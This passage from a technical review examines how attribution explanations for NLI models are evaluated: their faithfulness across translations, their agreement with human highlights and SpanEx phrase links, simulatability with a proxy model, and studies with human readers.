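The last three methods give each word a single score, which needs no combining. The methods differed much more than in removal tests on the same data, with a standard deviation across methods of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov attribute the small differences in removal tests to noise from unfamiliar inputs.

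The result for guided backpropagation fits the earlier explanation based on layer normalisation. It differs from an ordinary gradient only at ReLU activations, which these models don't use in their encoder layers. Its vector lengths also gave the same correlation as saliency. Its mean is therefore the mean of an ordinary signed gradient, which normalisation should reduce to zero. Saliency avoids this problem because it takes absolute values before averaging.

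Layer activation came second in the table, even though it doesn't use the predicted label. It scores words by the size of the numbers in one of the model's layers, so it would give the same heat map for entailment and contradiction. High agreement between translations can therefore come from general properties of words that have little to do with the prediction. A method that gave rare words high scores would probably do well too. The 0.72 for gradient times input shows that its vector lengths are consistent, but not that they are faithful.

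A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may use different clues in different languages, especially where it is less accurate, and errors in matching the words could lower the score too. For Thai, Swahili and Urdu, the average correlation over all methods was between 0.14 and 0.27, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages. Accuracy was also lower, at 58% to 63% compared with 73% to 77%. Across the seven languages, accuracy and explanation agreement had a correlation of 0.83.

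The averages also include pairs for which the model changes its label after translation, although the principle applies only when the outputs are similar. A stricter test would keep only pairs with the same label and nearly the same probability in both languages. It would also include layer activation, or another score that ignores the label, as a control. If a method did no better than this control, its result would show only that it treats translated words alike.

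## Words, word pairs or phrases: comparison with human reasons and usefulness

Because people read these explanations, researchers also compare them with human reasons and test whether they help readers predict or check the model. Annotators gave their reasons for sentence pairs by highlighting words or linking phrases, and the instructions they received strongly influenced both.

### The words that people highlight

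According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), e-SNLI's annotators highlighted about 18% of the words, many of them nouns, verbs and adjectives. Camburu and colleagues gave the annotators the correct label and encouraged them to focus on what was not obvious rather than on premise words that the hypothesis repeats. In the running example, an annotator who followed these instructions would not highlight "man" and "playing".

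The annotation instructions lower the scores of some faithful explanations. If BERT predicts entailment because two sentences share most of their words, a faithful heat map marks the shared words, which annotators had reason to skip. For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight only hypothesis words, so any premise word that a method marks counts as an error.

Highlights also vary from person to person. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators re-highlighted 201 e-SNLI pairs. The paper measured agreement as the number of words both people marked divided by the number either marked. If one person marks "guitar" and "banjo" and the other marks "a guitar" and "a banjo", the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The two annotators scored 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. Both could see the label and a written explanation, so people who had to find the reasons themselves would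 probably agree less. An attribution method that scores 0.7 against e-SNLI may therefore match the original highlights as closely as another person would.

In another NLI annotation project, described in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), the annotators' written explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted. Many highlights covered whole clauses when the explanation discussed only a few of the words. Stacey and colleagues avoided some of this noise when they trained SLR-NLI on e-SNLI. They used a highlight only if it consisted of consecutive words in the hypothesis, because scattered highlights did not consistently match the label of a span.

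*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) raises the more basic objection that e-SNLI's highlights are a by-product of collecting written explanations, not explanations themselves. Highlighting "guitar" and "banjo", for example, does not explain that the two instruments are different. Camburu and colleagues recognised this and required each written explanation to include some words that the annotator had not highlighted, to express the link. They checked 1,000 written explanations and found an error rate of 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where annotators often gave only one of several required reasons. The highlights for entailment may be incomplete in the same way.

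### Phrases with named relations

Unlike highlights, the SpanEx dataset records links between the two texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues published it with their Louvain method. It contains 7,071 instances, made up of 3,865 pairs from SNLI and 3,206 claim-and-evidence pairs from FEVER. For each instance, three professional annotators linked spans in one text to spans in the other and named the relation.

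| Relation | Example (premise / hypothesis) | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "two young children" / "two kids" | entailment |
| Hypernym (broader term) in the hypothesis | "French dinner" / "dinner" | entailment |
| Hypernym in the premise | "a couple" / "two married people" | neutral |
| Antonym | "two women" / "two men" | contradiction |
| No counterpart | a span that occurs only in the hypothesis | neutral |

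A program added the links between identical words and marked the spans without a counterpart. The annotators made links at two levels. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the high-level links connect "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking", while the low-level links connect single words such as "women" and "men".

SpanEx's annotators saw the correct label, and rules determined which relations they could use for it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, and antonyms were allowed only for contradictions. Annotations that broke the rules went back for correction. SpanEx therefore shows how people justify a label they already know, which may differ from how they would choose one themselves.

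The rules also make agreement between annotators look higher, because the label rules out some relations before they start. When all three linked the same two SNLI spans, they agreed on the relation with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on the spans. All three marked exactly the same two spans for only 24% of the high-level links in SNLI, or 65% if spans that share at least one word count as matching. Some of the remaining differences are complementary reasons for the same label.

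### Whether models depend on the same phrases

Ray Choudhury and colleagues used SpanEx to test six models: BERT base and large, each in a cased and an uncased version (with and without capital letters in the vocabulary), and RoBERTa base and large. They removed the linked spans from each pair and measured the drop in the predicted label's probability per removed token. They used the same two controls as in their Louvain tests, one fully random and one half random (an annotated span with a random phrase).

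For every label in both datasets, removing the low-level relations that support the label had a larger effect than removing two random phrases. The effect was also larger than that of the half-random control, except for entailment in SNLI. High-level links gave similar results for contradictory and neutral SNLI pairs, but on FEVER the controls mostly had larger effects than the annotated spans. High-level antonyms in FEVER average 6.5 tokens, compared with 1.4 at the low level. The long spans probably include many words that the models did not need, which lowers the effect per token.

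The exception for SNLI entailment resembles the problem with the two questions about Rome. Removing both halves of a match can leave the label unchanged, while the half-random control usually removes only one half. The exception is therefore weak evidence that the models did not use the words people chose.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues concluded that the models rely on relations consistent with human reasoning. The low-level results for contradiction support this, although the random phrases used as controls were fairly easy to beat. They contain many words like "is" and "the", whereas annotators chose mostly words that carry meaning. Using random nouns and verbs as controls would make the test harder.

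Spans linked by all three annotators also affected the models more than spans linked by only one. Ray Choudhury and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people share biases. A simpler explanation is that some pairs differ in one obvious detail, which every annotator notices and most models need in order to be accurate.

On FEVER, the two cased BERT models depended least on the relevant spans in refuted claims and in claims with too little evidence. The base model's F1 score fell from 86.2% on the full test set to 68.9% on the annotated instances, and the large model's fell from 87.2% to 46.8%. The other four models all scored above 81% on the annotated instances. A model that often predicts the wrong label is unlikely to depend on spans that justify the right one, which could explain the weak dependence. But SpanEx took its instances at random from the test set, and a fall of 40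 points is far too large to be chance. The two models may have had a technical problem with the annotated texts, in which case their results are weak evidence of how BERT reasons.

### Comparing the three types with equal amounts of text

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared scores for words, cross-sentence word pairs and span pairs. They fine-tuned BERT-base and BART, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, on SNLI and FEVER, then computed each type of score with three base techniques.

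| Base technique | Word scores | Word pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | KernelSHAP | bivariate Shapley, averaged over both directions | Louvain groups of these word pairs |
| Attention | weights between each word and the first token | weights between words of the two texts | Louvain groups of these word pairs |
| Integrated gradients | applied to word vectors | applied to attention weights | Louvain groups of these word pairs |

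Two models, two datasets and three techniques give 12 cases in which the types compete.

A span pair usually contains more words than a word pair, and masking more words tends to change more predictions. Sun and colleagues therefore counted the tokens in the top span pairs and extended the other explanations to the same number. If the top span pair were "playing a guitar" and "a banjo", which has five tokens, it would be compared with the top five words and with enough top word pairs to cover five words. This removes the advantage of length, but it also means that the single-word explanation has to include lower-ranked words even when "guitar" and "banjo" would have been enough.

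#### Removing and keeping words

In this comparison, comprehensiveness is how often masking the explanation changes the predicted label. Word scores were the most comprehensive in 7 of the 12 cases, and word pairs were in the other 5. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, but they always beat a random choice.

Span pairs did better on sufficiency, coming first in 7 cases, compared with 3 for word scores. But on FEVER, word scores always beat a random choice of words, while word pairs and span pairs did not reliably do so. It is also unclear whether a high sufficiency score is good. The formula counts labels that stay the same, so higher should be better, but the captions of the detailed charts say that lower is better.

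Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the use of whole phrases. Phrases include words that are unnecessary for the prediction, which lowers comprehensiveness, but they also give the model more meaningful input. This makes the sufficiency result weaker evidence of faithfulness. "Playing a guitar" and "a banjo" look more like the sentences in the fine-tuning data than five scattered words do, so the model may keep its label partly because the input is less unusual.

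#### Agreement with people

Sun and colleagues compared the explanations with SpanEx using average precision, which is high when the words that people chose come early in a ranking. The table gives the range of scores across the three base techniques, in percent, with the score for a random choice of the same type below each range.

| Explanation | BERT, SNLI | BERT, FEVER | BART, SNLI | BART, FEVER |
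|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word scores | 70.7–77.6 | 56.9–61.1 | 65.7–73.7 | 52.2–59.4 |
| Random words | 76.3 | 63.1 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| Word pairs | 73.2–79.6 | 66.9–70.5 | 75.9–86.1 | 63.4–71.0 |
| Random word pairs | 75.0 | 65.9 | 75.3 | 68.1 |
| Span pairs | 75.6–78.3 | 67.0–72.2 | 76.3–82.8 | 65.3–70.2 |
| Random span pairs | 77.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.5 |

Word scores agreed with people less than random words did in 10 of the 12 cases. Word pairs did worse than their random control in 4 cases and span pairs in 5, so both did better than single words, but not reliably well.

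A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of words that count as correct, so the high random scores mean that most words in an SNLI pair must have counted as human reasons. SpanEx links everything in the two sentences that matches or conflicts, whereas e-SNLI's highlights cover only 18% of the words. When most words count as correct, the measure can hardly separate a good explanation from a poor one.

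Comparing whole pairs is more informative because it tests whether a method links the right words to each other. Span pairs agreed with the human links better than word pairs did in all 12 cases. Random span pairs also agreed better than random word pairs on both models and datasets, so part of this advantage comes from spans being longer. The best result was 57.4%, for span pairs based on BERT's attention weights on SNLI, where random span pairs scored 33.8%.

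This result shows why agreement with people is no evidence of faithfulness. The explanation that best matched human links was built from last-layer attention weights that cannot affect BERT's label, such as those between "guitar" and "banjo".

#### The trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement

Span pairs matched human reasons better than word scores but were less comprehensive. Among the base techniques, Shapley-based explanations did well on comprehensiveness, but for BERT they agreed least with human links on both datasets. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users.

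One possible reason for this is that BERT relies on words that people do not regard as reasons, such as shared words or a "not" in the hypothesis. Low agreement would then reflect how the model works, and adjusting the method to match people better would hide this. Alternatively, the conflict may come from the length of the phrases, which include human-chosen words along with words that the model did not need. Shorter phrases could then improve comprehensiveness without hiding what the model relies on. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, but planting a known shortcut in the training data would help, because a faithful explanation should then disagree with people in a predictable way.

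#### How concentrated the scores are

Sun and colleagues also measured the complexity of each explanation as the entropy of its scores, which is low when a few parts dominate. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and two scores of 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69. Word pairs were generally more complex than word scores and span pairs, which were about equally complex.

Low entropy may make an explanation easier to read, but entropy does not account for phrase length. One link between two ten-word phrases can have the same entropy as one link between "guitar" and "banjo", although a reader learns much less from the link between the phrases.

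### A second model in place of a reader

An explanation is useful for understanding a model if it helps someone predict what the model will do. This property is called simulatability. Testing it on people is slow, so Sun and colleagues used a second model instead:

1. Collect the original model's predictions on a set of pairs.
2. Train a model of the same architecture to reproduce these predictions from the pairs alone.
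3. Train another copy on pairs that also contain the explanations, with symbols around the chosen words and numbers for their ranks.
4. Test both on new pairs, again giving the explanations to the second copy only, and subtract the first F1 score from the second.

Sun and colleagues report that span pairs brought the largest gain in 9 of the 12 cases, although the scores they list show 10. The largest gain from span pairs was 7.9 points, for BART on SNLI with the Shapley technique. In that case, word scores brought a gain of 8.3 points, the largest in the comparison.

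For BERT, the advantage of span pairs also depends on how they appear in the input, as well as on what they contain. When Sun and colleagues appended the explanations to the input as text, span pairs came first in only 2 of the 6 BERT cases but in all 6 BART cases. Some of the leads were a few tenths of a point.

Explanations given to the second model at test time can also reveal the predicted label, because Shapley values and integrated gradients are usually computed for that label. Sun and colleagues argue that providing explanations at test time is safe because they contain only words from the input, but the choice of words can still reveal the label. For example, a method could mark the first word for entailment, the second for neutral and the third for contradiction. The second model would soon learn this pattern and predict every label correctly, but a person would learn nothing about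 the original model's reasons. A stricter test would provide explanations only during training, so that the second model had to learn how the original behaves.

The scores also lack a control with randomly marked words, which would show how much of the gain comes from the markings themselves. A model trained on thousands of explanations can use faint statistical patterns that a person reading a few heat maps would miss. Sun and colleagues defend the method by citing earlier work in which automated scores correlated with human results, and they propose using it to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. The method is better suited to that purpose than to supporting claims about what people will understand.

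### Studies with human readers

Most human studies of explanations for text pairs have used longer texts than those in SNLI. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 271 participants had to match a summary to one of three news articles under a time limit. Everyone saw a similarity score for each article, computed by comparing its vector with the summary's, as in a Siamese encoder. A control group saw only these scores. The other groups also saw highlights in the articles, produced by SHAP, an automatic summariser, or one of two methods designed to find details that matched the summary.

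SHAP highlights made participants less accurate than the control group. The summariser's highlights made participants slower and less accurate, while the two purpose-built methods made them faster and more accurate. A large majority of participants in every group with highlights still found them helpful, so asking users whether an explanation helps is a poor substitute for measuring whether it does.

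Kim and colleagues measured whether highlights helped with the task. A highlight can fail to help while accurately showing what the model relied on, so the result for SHAP does not show that its highlights were unfaithful. On the hard questions, choosing the article with the highest similarity score was right only 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing among three. Even a faithful explanation would therefore point to words that produced an uninformative score. The purpose-built highlights could help because they did not have to explain that score.

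*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) uses a task closer to NLI. Participants judged whether a statement followed from a confidentiality agreement, with predictions from Flan-T5-3B to help them. Some also saw highlights based on gradient times input, while others saw influential training examples instead. When asked an open question about how the explanations affected their decisions, participants most often said that they pointed to relevant passages (49.1% of responses). Another 7.3% found them unhelpful. One participant rejected the model's answer because none of the highlighted sentences supported it. Highlights can thus direct a reader to the evidence in a long contract, but they would help much less in this way with an SNLI pair, which is short enough to read in full.

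Evidence was also central in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), a fact-checking study that used written explanations instead of highlights. Participants saw a claim and an AI system's verdict and certainty, with an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the uncertainty, or no explanation. They could open two evidence passages before accepting or rejecting the verdict. They relied on the evidence in every condition, but used it less often when they had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

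Sun (2026) gives more figures from this study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that continues the comparison of words, word pairs and span pairs. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in usefulness. Sun suggests that easy access to the evidence may have hidden a difference, because readers could make up for a weak explanation by checking the source.

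The thesis also uses span pairs to generate written explanations of why a model is uncertain about a claim. One version strongly steers the model's attention towards the extracted span pairs, while the other only mentions them in the prompt. The steered explanations were more faithful in the thesis's tests, but people rated the prompted ones as more helpful. Sun attributes this to fragmentary spans, which leave out context that readers want. Faithfulness and human preference therefore still conflict when fluent text replaces the heat map.

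In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants had a negative view of heat maps that highlighted words. They wanted fewer highlights, with notes on why the words mattered. For sentence pairs, the relation names in SpanEx could serve as such notes, but the Louvain method does not produce relation names.

Preferences don't show whether people have understood the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tests this more directly by asking participants to edit a text to lower a BERT classifier's confidence, then measuring whether it falls. Participants preferred to edit highlighted words, and their edits lowered confidence more when the highlights came from integrated gradients than when they came from LIME. Highlights based on a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT also worked better than those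 from LIME.

That experiment used single texts, but the design would suit NLI well. Participants could see a sentence pair and its predicted label, with highlighted words, linked phrases or no explanation. They would then try to change the label by replacing one word in the premise. If the model ignored the premise, no such edit would work, and a good explanation should help participants predict this before they try.
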